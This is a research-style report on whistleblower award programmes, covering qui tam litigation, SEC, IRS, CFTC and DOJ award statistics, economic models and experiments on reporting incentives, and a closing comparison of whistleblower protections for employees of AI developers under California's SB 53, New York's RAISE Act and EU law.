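The qui tam suit may not survive in its present form. The Florida case that tested it began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they had given Medicare false diagnosis codes to collect more money. The Justice Department declined to join, and the district court dismissed the suit, ruling that Zafirov was not a properly appointed officer.

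In *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit revived the suit on narrow grounds. An officer must hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority. The judges held that a whistleblower's position is not continuing, because it lasts for a single case, pays only if the case succeeds and cannot pass to a successor. That settled the matter, so they did not decide whether whistleblowers exercise significant authority. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

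Both objections still before the district court concern the President's powers. The companies say the President has too little control over whistleblowers to ensure, as the Constitution requires, that they carry out the law faithfully. They also argue that the power to sue on the government's behalf belongs to the President alone.

Whistleblowers can keep filing suits for now, but Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* suggests the decision may do little to stop the growing number of challenges. Seyfarth notes that at least three Supreme Court justices have signalled interest in the question, and the Court needs four votes to take a case. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*, thinks review may be less likely because the appeals courts agree.

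Courts may be more willing to uphold qui tam suits if the government keeps firm control over them. On November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trials. The Justice Department had declined to join the suit but later stepped in to end it, partly because it conflicted with federal health policy. Judge Don Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, wrote that "the Government retains the right to seek to end it". That power helps answer the objection about presidential control, but it also makes awards less certain, since a whistleblower can spend years on a suit and then lose it because the government changes its position.

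If the Supreme Court struck down qui tam suits, Congress could still pay for tips. The agency would decide whether to bring a case, which avoids the main objection to qui tam suits.

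## What award programmes for tips have delivered at the SEC and other agencies

The SEC could pay for tips long before the Dodd-Frank Act, but it rarely did. A programme that began in 1989 covered only insider trading, and few people knew about it, even at the agency. In 20 years the SEC made five awards, the largest $55,220, according to Austin's *What Effect Has the SEC's Whistleblower Award Program had on Ponzi Schemes*. The present programme opened in August 2011 and covers all kinds of securities violations. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

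### Two people distort the count of tips

The SEC's new programme received 334 tips in its first seven weeks. The annual total rose from 3,001 in fiscal 2012 to 6,911 in fiscal 2020, and passed 12,000 the following year. By fiscal 2025 it had reached about 27,000, about nine times the 2012 figure.

Awards did not cause all of this growth. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Employees who wanted the right to sue for double back pay now had to send the agency a tip, even if they had no interest in an award. Tips rose by about 16% that year, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributes part of the increase to the ruling.

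The most recent totals are harder to interpret because two people together sent nearly 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023, over 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025.

| Fiscal year | All tips | Change | Tips without the two filers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | | about 11,400 | |
| 2024 | 24,980 | +36% | about 11,000 | −3% |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | +8% | about 15,000 | +36% |

The total number of tips jumped in 2024 and then levelled off, but without the two filers it dipped slightly in 2024 and jumped in 2025. The adjusted figures may still include other heavy filers. In 2024, more tips came from South Carolina than from any other state, ahead of Florida, California and Texas, possibly because of one prolific filer.

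Even the jump in 2025 may have little to do with awards. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds that year, nearly 19% more than the year before. Subtracting the whistleblower tips leaves roughly 20,000 other reports in 2024 and 27,000 in 2025, an increase of about a third. Most of these other reports presumably came from people not seeking an award, yet their number grew almost as fast as the adjusted count of whistleblower tips. More fraud, anxious investors or an easier online form could have raised both numbers.

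### Awards fell while tips rose

The SEC awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in fiscal 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. It awarded less in the next three years, based on figures from the law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) and the SEC's own reports.

| Fiscal year | Awards | People | Average award | Enforcement actions | Money ordered |
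|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | 456 | $2.7 billion (adjusted) |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | 348 | $1.1 billion |

The adjusted figure for 2025 leaves out judgments in one long-running Ponzi case and amounts already satisfied through other cases. With them, the total would be $17.9 billion.

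Awards fell in 2025 because they were smaller, while the number of winners barely changed. The 2024 total included $98 million for two people. The other 45 averaged about $3.5 million each, still nearly three times the 2025 average. In 2026 one award of over $50 million, described in Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026), made up almost a third of the year's total. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of that year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but the full year had more winners than any year since 2023. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still considers the agency stingier than it used to be.

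Whistleblower advocates warned that the drop would discourage people from reporting. Tips did not fall in 2025, but this is weak evidence that money doesn't matter. Whistleblowers in qualifying cases were still entitled to 10 to 30% of the sanctions. Someone who sent a tip in 2025 could not expect an award for years, and probably did not know what the SEC had awarded that spring. The SEC also paid whistleblowers more in fiscal 2025 than the headline figure suggests, $170 million in total, apparently mostly for awards it had granted earlier.

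The SEC could also be losing its best tips without the total falling. A senior employee who consults a specialist lawyer is far more likely to hear about shrinking awards than someone who fills in the online form without one. If 50 such employees stayed silent and 1,000 strangers sent rumours, the total would rise. Checking this would require the SEC to publish how many of each year's tips led to an investigation or a sanction.

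Future awards depend on today's sanctions. If tips had led to every case the SEC brought in 2026 and the SEC collected every dollar of the sanctions, whistleblowers would receive about $330 million at the maximum rate of 30%, excluding awards for related cases at other agencies. The actual sum will be much smaller because whistleblowers contribute to only some cases.

### From a tip to a payment

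Most tips reach the SEC through an online portal. Its Office of Market Intelligence, whose staff include lawyers, accountants and market surveillance specialists, sorts them and passes on those that seem worth pursuing. Enforcement staff may then open an investigation or use the tip in one already under way. Of the 47 people who won awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted a new investigation or examination and 20 had contributed to an existing one.

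If the case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their information helped has 90 days to claim an award. The whistleblower office asks the investigators what each claimant contributed. A panel of staff then issues a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest. The five-member Commission has 30 days to review the final proposal. A claimant who loses can appeal to a federal court.

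Awards take years. Reporting on fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) said that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, and the 90-day window for claiming an award opens only after that. Processing the claims takes more time, and the National Whistleblower Center is campaigning against what it calls "crippling delays". In fiscal 2024 the SEC's whistleblower office received 396 award applications, while the Commission issued 163 final orders. One order can settle several claims, so the backlog did not necessarily grow by the difference.

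Most claimants lose. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, a success rate of about 15%. Staff recommended 82 awards that year and issued 198 summary denials, which may have lowered the rate by clearing out weak claims. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, the first head of the whistleblower office and now a lawyer for claimants, was cautiously optimistic about the year ahead. More people won awards in 2026, which suggests he was right.

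The SEC can deny an award even when the tip was true. It denies claims when investigators never used the information, when the person came forward only after the agency contacted them, or when the person never sent the information to the SEC. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He approached the SEC only when its investigation was well advanced, and a court agreed that he was not entitled to an award.

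People sent about 39,800 tips from 2012 to 2020, and 444 people had won awards by September 2024. If most of those awards came from tips sent by 2020, roughly 1.1% of tips earned an award. Spread across all 39,800 tips, the $2.2 billion in awards averages about $55,000 per tip before the lawyer's share, compared with about $550,000 per qui tam suit. Sending a tip takes far less effort than filing a suit, so the average tip is probably much weaker. An employee holding internal documents would have better odds than either average implies.

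About 38% of award recipients in fiscal 2024 were outsiders, such as investors, competitors or market observers. Their investigative work may have been valuable, but most had no job at the company to lose, so their awards provide little evidence about whether money overcomes an employee's fear of retaliation.

### Keeping out false and worthless tips

The SEC has several defences against bad tips, each for a different problem. The $1 million minimum spares it from calculating awards in small cases, but doesn't screen out lies about large ones. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to the agency forfeits the award and risks prosecution, but that won't stop people who sincerely believe a rumour.

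The Commission can also permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous award claims. It barred one claimant in fiscal 2024 and five in 2025. But the bar depends on the number of frivolous award claims, so it does not directly stop someone who sends thousands of tips and seldom claims an award.

Other rules penalise whistleblowers who wait. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The reductions for delay suggest that some whistleblowers delay reporting evidence, although fear is as plausible a reason as hope of a larger award.

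The model of false reports mentioned earlier, by the economists Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, shows how large an award can be before it tempts someone to accuse an innocent company. A simplified version has two conditions:

honest employees report if hA > C

liars stay silent if eA < dF

A is the award, and C is the loss an honest employee suffers by reporting. h is the chance that a true report leads to a conviction, and e is the chance that a false one does. d is the chance that a court punishes a person who lies in a report, and F is the size of the punishment. The liar here has already left the company and so does not fear retaliation.

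Suppose that C is $180,000 and F is $500,000. In a country with reliable courts, let h = 60%, e = 5% and d = 30%. Honest employees then need an award of more than $300,000, and liars stay silent as long as it is below $3 million. Any award between those figures attracts only true reports. In a country with weak courts, let h = 40%, e = 30% and d = 10%. Honest employees now need more than $450,000, but anything above $167,000 tempts liars, so no award attracts honest employees without also attracting liars. Raising the punishment to more than $1.35 million would make such an award possible. But courts that make many mistakes would also punish some honest employees, who might then keep quiet.

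In the model, an award programme that works in one country can fail in another, and punishment alone cannot protect a programme that pays tens of millions of dollars. With a $50 million award and the figures for reliable courts, lying would be profitable unless fewer than 0.3% of false reports succeeded. The SEC's main protection is that it investigates before it sanctions anyone, and companies facing large penalties can afford to contest them.

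The model is less useful for understanding the two people who sent 12,000 tips. Someone who enjoys filing complaints, or sees each one as a free chance at an award, may never persuade a court of anything, and the harm they do is the time staff spend reading their tips.

### Did the awards catch more Ponzi schemes?

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser uses new investors' money to pay earlier ones. His fraud was one of the main reasons the SEC asked Congress for an award programme, so Austin tested whether the programme had helped the agency catch other Ponzi schemes. Organisers constantly pitch these schemes to new people, many of whom could become suspicious and report them.

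Austin collected the SEC's announcements of Ponzi cases for the seven years before August 2011 and the ten years after. The SEC brought about as many cases a year in both periods, and the schemes had run for about as long before the agency stopped them. Austin concluded that the award programme had no real effect on the number of cases.

The yearly case counts are less conclusive. The SEC brought an average of 34.7 cases a year before the programme and 33.5 after it began. But the earlier average includes 58 cases in 2008/9 and 57 in 2009/10, when the financial crisis caused many schemes to collapse. Without those two years, the earlier average falls to 25.6, and the later one is about 31% higher. This increase doesn't prove that awards worked, because the SEC was also under pressure after Madoff to look harder for similar frauds, and its enforcement budget rose from $318 million in 2008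 to $589 million in 2020.

The typical scheme did become smaller, in both the median number of victims and the median amount raised. If this was because tips exposed schemes before they could grow, the schemes should also have been younger when the SEC stopped them, and they were not. The fall in the amount raised was also clearest in the last five years of the study, well after awards began. As Austin points out, Madoff's notoriety may have made investors warier. Alternatively, the SEC may have begun to pursue smaller cases. Austin cites a 2015 study by Caroline Dayton, which found that the agency brought more cases of the kinds likely to involve a whistleblower, and that the median penalties in those cases fell.

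A before-and-after count like this can rule out a dramatic change, such as a lasting doubling of Ponzi cases, but it cannot separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes around 2011. The number of undetected schemes is also unknown, and the SEC conceals which cases began with a whistleblower. A comparison with similar frauds policed by a regulator that paid no awards would be more informative.

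### Tax awards before and after the law required them

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has paid informants since the nineteenth century. Before 2006 it chose whether to pay and how much, generally up to 15% of what it collected, capped at $10 million. In December 2006 Congress required it to pay 15 to 30% in cases with more than $2 million in dispute, removed the cap for those cases and let whistleblowers challenge the agency's award decisions in court. Smaller cases stayed under the old rules.

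The new law made much larger awards possible, including the $104 million that went to Bradley Birkenfeld. The IRS has since paid more than $1 billion on over $6 billion in collections. The $6 billion is a gross figure, since auditors might have found some of the tax anyway. Payment is slow because the IRS must first finish the audit, wait for the taxpayer's appeals to end and collect the money. By the early 2020s the larger awards were taking about a decade on average.

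The IRS still promotes its whistleblower programme, crediting tipsters with helping to expose tax fraud and recover unpaid tax (Cohn, 2026, *IRS marks National Whistleblower Day*). The National Whistleblower Center, meanwhile, is campaigning to save the programme. The two positions are compatible, since a programme can bring in useful information and still treat its informants badly.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), followed the American example in November 2025. Its new scheme offers 15 to 30% of the tax collected when a tip leads to at least £1.5 million, so a successful tip could earn £225,000 or more. Previously, HMRC made small discretionary payments that totalled less than £1 million a year. Awards are still discretionary, and HMRC pays them only after it collects the tax, so it is too early to judge the scheme by the tax it brings in.

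The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, runs a programme similar to the SEC's with a much smaller staff. In 2021 Congress had to fund the agency's whistleblower office separately because one very large expected award threatened to drain the account that also paid the office's costs. The agency's awards still come in bursts. *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) describes the awards the agency announced in September. Two months later it awarded a little over $11 million to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

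### Paying before the case is over

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which is meant to shorten the wait for awards. The department's Criminal Division had started a pilot in 2024 that paid whistleblowers out of assets forfeited in corporate crime cases. The new programme offers an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. It has $25 million and covers certain health care offences and fraud on government programmes, according to *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026).

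Officials have given different accounts of when whistleblowers qualify. Colin McDonald, the official in charge, said they could receive money once there was an arrest. A White House official said a tip must lead to a conviction or a significant federal enforcement action. Both could be true if the department pays part of the award early and the rest later. President Trump described the award as a 1% commission. On a $10 million fraud, that would be $100,000, compared with at least $1.5 million for a whistleblower who recovered the same amount through a successful qui tam suit. An employee who needs money soon after losing a job might still prefer the smaller, faster payment.

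Early payment also weakens a safeguard against false reports. Prosecutors need much less evidence to charge someone than to convict them, so more false reports could earn money, which would raise e in the model of false reports. The much smaller award would offset some of the added temptation to report falsely.

McDonald said the programme received thousands of tips within days (Bacall, 2026, *DOJ flooded with thousands of fraud tips after cash incentive launch*). This shows that publicity and money can attract tips quickly. Nobody yet knows how many of the tips are true, or how many the department would have received without the offer. Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* also raises the possibility that companies will rush to report themselves first.

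### Are agencies swamped or short of investigators?

Critics of awards fear that agencies will receive more tips than they can handle. Supporters reply that agencies lack the staff to pursue the good ones. Smaller awards might help with an excess of tips, but they would only make a staff shortage less visible.

A rough calculation suggests that reading tips takes less staff time than investigating them. If each of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 took half an hour to read and sort, the total would be 13,500 hours, or a year's work for seven or eight full-time employees. Two investigators working on one fraud for two years would use about 7,200 hours, so reading the whole year's tips would take about as many hours as two such investigations. Thousands of repetitive tips from the same two people would take less time each.

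Plausible tips that turn out to be wrong take much more time. If 1% of the tips each led to 50 wasted hours, they would take as much time as reading all 27,000. In fiscal 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 investigations without bringing a case, more than twice the number of enforcement actions it filed. Some of those investigations had nothing to do with whistleblowers, and some may have ended because the agency's priorities changed.

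The Madoff case is a clear example of an agency failing to use a good tip. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005 that Madoff might be running a Ponzi scheme. The agency misjudged his information and acted only in 2008, after Madoff's sons came forward. The award programme did not exist yet, so a large volume of tips from people seeking awards cannot explain the failure.

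The SEC has brought fewer enforcement cases since 2024, even though tips have increased. This was its leaders' choice rather than the result of overload. They criticised their predecessors for pursuing record-keeping violations that had not harmed investors, and redirected staff to fraud. The law firm Outten & Golden, which represents whistleblowers, notes that the agency has also merged field offices and disbanded some enforcement units. WilmerHale expects a new office that uses AI to speed up document review and spot anomalies sooner, which could free investigators' time.

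Awards create work that an ordinary tip line avoids, because someone has to decide who deserves the money. In 2024 the SEC's whistleblower office had 18 lawyers, and assessing award claims took up much of their time. They also had to ask investigators for sworn accounts of what each claimant had contributed, which took them away from new cases. More staff would shorten the wait for payment, and so would quicker rejection of claimants who had nothing to do with the case. The SEC now uses a simplified procedure for the most straightforward denials.

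## Do payments displace internal reporting or moral motives?

An award can bring an agency a good tip and still do harm if the employee would otherwise have told the company, which could have fixed the problem sooner. It can also discourage people who would have reported without payment. Critics often conflate the first objection, which is about where employees take their evidence, with the second, which is about why they speak up at all.

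### Most whistleblowers tell the company first

Most employees who use the existing award programmes don't go straight to the government, though a critic of awards proposed by the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warns in Mondaq's *New whistleblower rules encourage a nation of paid informants* that large payments may lead employees to do so. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) collects three counts. Of 22 employees who brought qui tam suits against drug companies that later settled, 18 had raised the matter internally first. Of 107 employees who filed qui tam suits between 2007 and 2010, 96 had done the same. Among SEC award winners who had worked for the company they reported, about 83% had told the company first or understood that it already knew.

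In one of the drug-company cases, a Pfizer employee followed the usual sequence of reporting internally before suing. He told the company that it was illegally marketing its drug Bextra for uses that regulators had declined to approve, and he filed a qui tam suit when it carried on. Pfizer eventually paid $2.3 billion, and he received about $51.5 million.

These counts have no comparison group. If 95% of similar employees would have gone to the company first if there were no awards, a figure of 83% would suggest that awards displace some internal reporting.

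Dey and colleagues come closer to a test by comparing court districts before and after rulings that raised the payoff. They found no fall in the share of suits in which the employee had first reported internally, but they could have missed a small shift. If 80 of 100 suits began with an internal report and all seven additional suits skipped that step, the share would drop only to about 75%.

The data also omit concerns settled without a suit, and employees who gather evidence without saying anything at work and then never sue. An employee who has already hired a lawyer and tells a manager only as a formality counts as having reported internally.

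Still, the response to the rulings was small, which limits how much damage the larger awards can have done. A 6.9% increase in every district would mean about 19 more suits a year nationwide. Even if all 19 employees would otherwise have settled the matter inside the company, that is very few compared with the number of reports companies receive. Introducing an award where none existed could have a larger effect.

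### What internal reports are worth

Losing internal reports matters more if companies use them well. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The researchers gave figures from an earlier version of the paper in a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. Companies that used their systems more, by one standard deviation, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

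A company that receives more internal reports is therefore not necessarily in worse shape. But the reports may not be the reason for the fewer lawsuits. Companies that encourage staff to speak up are probably better run in other ways, and Stubben and Welch found that companies with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used the systems less. Many of the reports concerned harassment or theft, for which no regulator pays an award. The results may not apply to newer channels, such as those for safety concerns at AI developers.

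Some companies respond badly to internal reports. The employees in Dey and colleagues' data most often said that the company had ignored their concern. They described an attempted cover-up in 10% of allegations and an internal investigation in only 6%. These figures mostly leave out companies that fixed the problem.

The companies that defended internal channels most publicly seem to have had weaker ones than their peers. When the SEC consulted on its award rules in 2010, all 283 corporate respondents who addressed the point objected to letting employees bypass the company. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) cites a study by Baloria and colleagues, which found that companies lobbying against the rules had weaker compliance programmes than similar companies that did not lobby. Their chief executives were also more likely to chair the board.

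Baloria and colleagues then looked at share prices around events that made the rules more or less likely. When the rules advanced, the lobbying companies' shares did better than similar companies' shares, which suggests investors expected the rules to help the lobbying companies. The events were spread over more than two years of wider financial reform, so other news could have moved the prices. A company with a poor hotline may still be right that awards would draw reports away from it. The study mainly undermines the claim that the rules threatened systems that were working well.

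Awards may also change how companies handle the reports they do receive. Experts cited by Law360 say companies may hurry their internal investigations so that they can report themselves before a whistleblower does. Temple Law School's *Are Corporations the New Whistleblowers?* likewise describes a "race" to disclose first. Faster disclosure is part of what the government wants, but a company that discloses before it has finished investigating may blame the wrong people or confess to a violation that didn't happen. This is still a prediction, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

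### The SEC rewards internal reports, but the law may not protect them

The SEC refused to make internal reporting a condition of an award, and two of its five commissioners voted against the final rules. It tried instead to make sure that employees who went to their company first would not be worse off. If an employee contacts the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats her information as if it had arrived on the day of her internal report. For example, if she tells the compliance office on March 1 and the SEC on June 15, she is still ahead of a colleague who sent the SEC a tip on April 1. If the company investigates and gives the SEC its findings, she gets credit for those too. The SEC can also raise an award for someone who used internal channels and, as Iwasaki notes, reduce one for someone who interfered with them.

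The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* encourages employees to report to the SEC rather than only internally, because it limits Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to those who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. He had not contacted the SEC, so the justices held unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint.

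If the employee in the example lost her job on April 15, the 120-day rule would still let her send her tip in June and claim an award, but she could not get Dodd-Frank's double back pay because she had not contacted the SEC before she was fired. In the earlier invented example, double back pay lowered the expected cost of reporting by $40,000, so contacting the SEC before speaking to a manager could be worth that much to an employee even without an award.

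Confidentiality is a poor substitute for legal protection. Spagnolo and Nyreröd point out that companies can often work out who sent a confidential tip, partly because most whistleblowers have already raised the matter at work. An employee can avoid much of this problem by reporting to the company and the SEC on the same day, which preserves the right to sue and eligibility for an award while still giving the company a chance to stop the wrongdoing.

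### How a very large award could silence an employee

Iwasaki's model explains how awards might both encourage and discourage internal reports. An employee sees wrongdoing coming and can tell the compliance office. The company then decides whether to go ahead, and if it does, the employee can go to the regulator for an award. Once the award is large enough to make that threat believable, a simplified version of the employee's choice is to report internally if

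x(m − (A − C)) > k

Here m is the value the employee places on preventing the harm, A is the award, and C is the cost of going to the regulator. An internal report lowers the chance of the wrongdoing by x and costs the employee k.

Let m = $300,000, C = $180,000, x = 0.5 and k = $10,000. If the award is below $180,000, the employee would lose money by going to the regulator. The company knows this and ignores her, so telling the compliance office achieves little. Between $180,000 and $460,000, her threat to go to the regulator is credible and she still prefers to prevent the harm, so she reports internally. Above $460,000, she does better by saying nothing internally, letting the wrongdoing happen and collecting the award. Internal reporting therefore rises and then falls as the award grows.

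*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a separate model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which awards can also be too large.

The peak of Iwasaki's curve is probably further away in practice. The model assumes that the employee is certain of her award and has no rivals, but a real employee who waits may lose the money to a colleague, or the SEC may reduce it because of the delay. The model also assumes an honest compliance office. An employee who distrusts hers has less reason to report internally, whatever the size of the award.

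### Small payments and moral motives

In the inequality introduced at the start, an employee reports if m + qA exceeds the expected cost. An offer of money raises qA, but the objection about motives is that it may also lower m by making a moral act feel like a transaction. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out.

Suppose reporting would cost an employee $180,000 and she values a remedy at $190,000, so she would report without payment. If an offer of money lowers that value by $15,000, a certain payment of $1,000 brings the total to only $176,000, and she stays silent. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million has an expected value of $100,000, which is enough for her to report. An employee who valued the remedy at $300,000 would report in every case. On this reasoning, payments deter reporting when they are small and the employee was only just willing to report without them.

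Feldman and Lobel tested this in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) with an online survey of 2,081 American employees. Everyone read the same story about a construction company that used inferior parts on a public highway, skipped required tests and overcharged the government by about $10 million. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight legal rules and asked how likely they would be to report, on a scale of 1 to 10. They then split the respondents in half by how serious each person thought the misconduct was. The table shows the average answers for six of the rules.

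| Legal rule | Everyone | Thought it less serious | Thought it more serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 award | 7.91 | 7.08 | 8.85 |
| $1 million award | 8.50 | 8.30 | 8.73 |
| Protection against dismissal | 8.46 | 7.92 | 8.86 |
| Legal duty to report | 8.39 | 7.90 | 8.92 |
| Duty and $1,000 award | 8.36 | 7.55 | 9.26 |
| Duty and $1 million award | 8.71 | 8.21 | 9.30 |

People who thought the misconduct very serious said they would probably report under any rule. Among the others, the $1,000 award produced the lowest score, below protection or a duty without payment, and the $1 million award produced the highest. The inequality predicts this pattern.

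The evidence that a small payment is worse than none is weaker than it looks. Every group had some legal rule, so the survey cannot compare a small award with no incentive at all. Among respondents who thought the misconduct less serious, the researchers report that the $1,000 award did significantly worse than the $1 million award, but they don't report that it did significantly worse than protection or a duty alone. They acknowledge in a footnote that crowding out was significant only for women and for predictions about other people. All respondents also judged the same story, so the table compares people with different views of one fraud and doesn't show how anyone would react to a milder or more serious one.

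Awards also lowered respect for whistleblowers. Respondents rated their respect for a colleague who reported at 8.53 under a protection rule, 7.87 with a $1,000 award and 7.64 with a $1 million award. Most of the drop came with the $1,000 award, which is little compensation for the lost respect.

American awards are rarely small in this sense, since even 10% of the smallest sanction that qualifies for an SEC award is $100,000. Some other programmes pay far less. Spagnolo and Nyreröd list awards for exposing cartels that are capped at about €10,000 in Pakistan and €100,000 in Slovakia. They think awards of this size are very unlikely to increase reporting, because whistleblowers lose more from retaliation. That would be enough to make the awards fail even if they did not harm anyone's motives.

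### What people say they would do

Respondents rated their own likelihood of reporting at 8.4 on average, their co-workers' at 6.3 and most people's at 5.5. They can't nearly all be more honest than everyone else, so the scores almost certainly exaggerate how many would report.

The comparison between rules is more reliable, because people were randomly assigned to a rule and every group had the same reason to flatter themselves. But people offered $1 million may have flattered themselves more, by understating how tempting the money was. Also, people who only imagine being fired do not feel the fear of it.

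The survey also gives a reason to distrust whistleblowers' explanations of their own motives. When Feldman and Lobel asked respondents what had influenced them, they ranked a legal duty well above a large award, although the large award had raised their scores at least as much. Iwasaki cites interviews in which qui tam whistleblowers describe guilt or a sense of duty. These whistleblowers may be sincere and still understate the role of money.

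### What students did for real money

Butler and colleagues studied choices with consequences rather than stated intentions. They recruited 471 people from a pool of students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for a game in which small firms could profit at the public's expense. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved problems as a team to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law, which doubled the firm's shared fund but took $1 from each of six members of the public. Employees, who also gained from this, decided in advance whether to report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

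In some sessions, the researchers paid employees $5 for reporting, which turned the cost of reporting into a gain of $2.50. They also varied whether members of the public could send employees who reported a smiling or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the manager's conduct cost them money or only the firm knew.

| What the public knew and could do | Reported without an award | Reported with an award |
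|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could send messages | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of the harm, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could send messages | 18% | 57% |

Awards at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings. Butler and colleagues found that awards worked well when an informed public could express its opinion. They had expected the opposite, that money would make whistleblowers look greedy and so reduce the pleasure they took in public approval.

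The award made no difference in one condition, when the public knew about the harm but could not respond. The researchers suggest that visible harm may have strengthened employees' moral motives and that money then displaced them. If so, more employees should have reported without an award when the harm was visible, but the rate was only 23%, against 19% when it was hidden. The groups were also small. When the public knew but could not respond, five of 22 employees reported without an award and five of 24 reported with one. The researchers had not designed the experiment to look for this effect and call their explanations speculative.

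Severity means something different in this experiment than in the survey. The manager's conduct did the same damage in every session, and employees always knew about it, but the victims knew only in some sessions. The results are therefore evidence about how public awareness affects whistleblowers, and cannot confirm that payments matter less when an employee is outraged.

An experiment like this can establish that money changed behaviour, because eligibility for the award was random and the researchers saw every decision, including decisions not to report. But the size of the effect may not carry over to an engineer who depends on their salary, since the students risked only $2.50 and a working relationship that had lasted about an hour. Their award was also certain, immediate and twice the cost of reporting, whereas a real whistleblower faces a small chance of payment after several years.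 The large effects in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a statute would achieve. The study is also weak evidence on deterrence, because only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law.

### When the report harms a colleague

The clearest sign that payment can backfire comes from a field experiment. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2020) asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan education ministry about colleagues who failed to turn up for work. Some heard examples of the penalties that absentees might face. In this group, 15% reported a colleague without payment and only 10% with it, according to the published version (Fiorin, 2023). Among employees guaranteed that the government would never see their reports, payment raised reporting from 6% to 12%.

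The employees would evidently take money for information, but not for getting a colleague punished. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, an experiment prompted by the Dodd-Frank awards, also found that financial incentives can discourage reporting in some contexts.

Fiorin's result may not apply to large awards for exposing a company. The ministry's employees were reporting co-workers for missing work, while a fraud report usually targets an employer with far more power than the whistleblower. But reporting a company often puts colleagues' jobs at risk, and the award may discourage an employee who feels loyal to them from reporting.

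## What employees of AI developers may report, and what the law gives them

The US has no federal whistleblower statute for AI. An engineer who thinks her company's model is dangerous has to rely on state law, or on federal laws about fraud and government contracts. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. New York's governor signed an amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2, 2026.

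| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Private suit | Employer pays winner's legal fees | Award | Maximum penalty on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of serious AI incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Yes | If the court orders it | None | $10,000 for retaliation; $1 million for breaking safety duties |
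| California's general law | All employees | Any violation of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers | Yes | If the court orders it | None | $10,000 for retaliation |
| New York Labor Law and RAISE Act | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Managers, usually first; public bodies | Yes | If the court orders it | None | $10,000 for retaliation; $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking RAISE Act duties |
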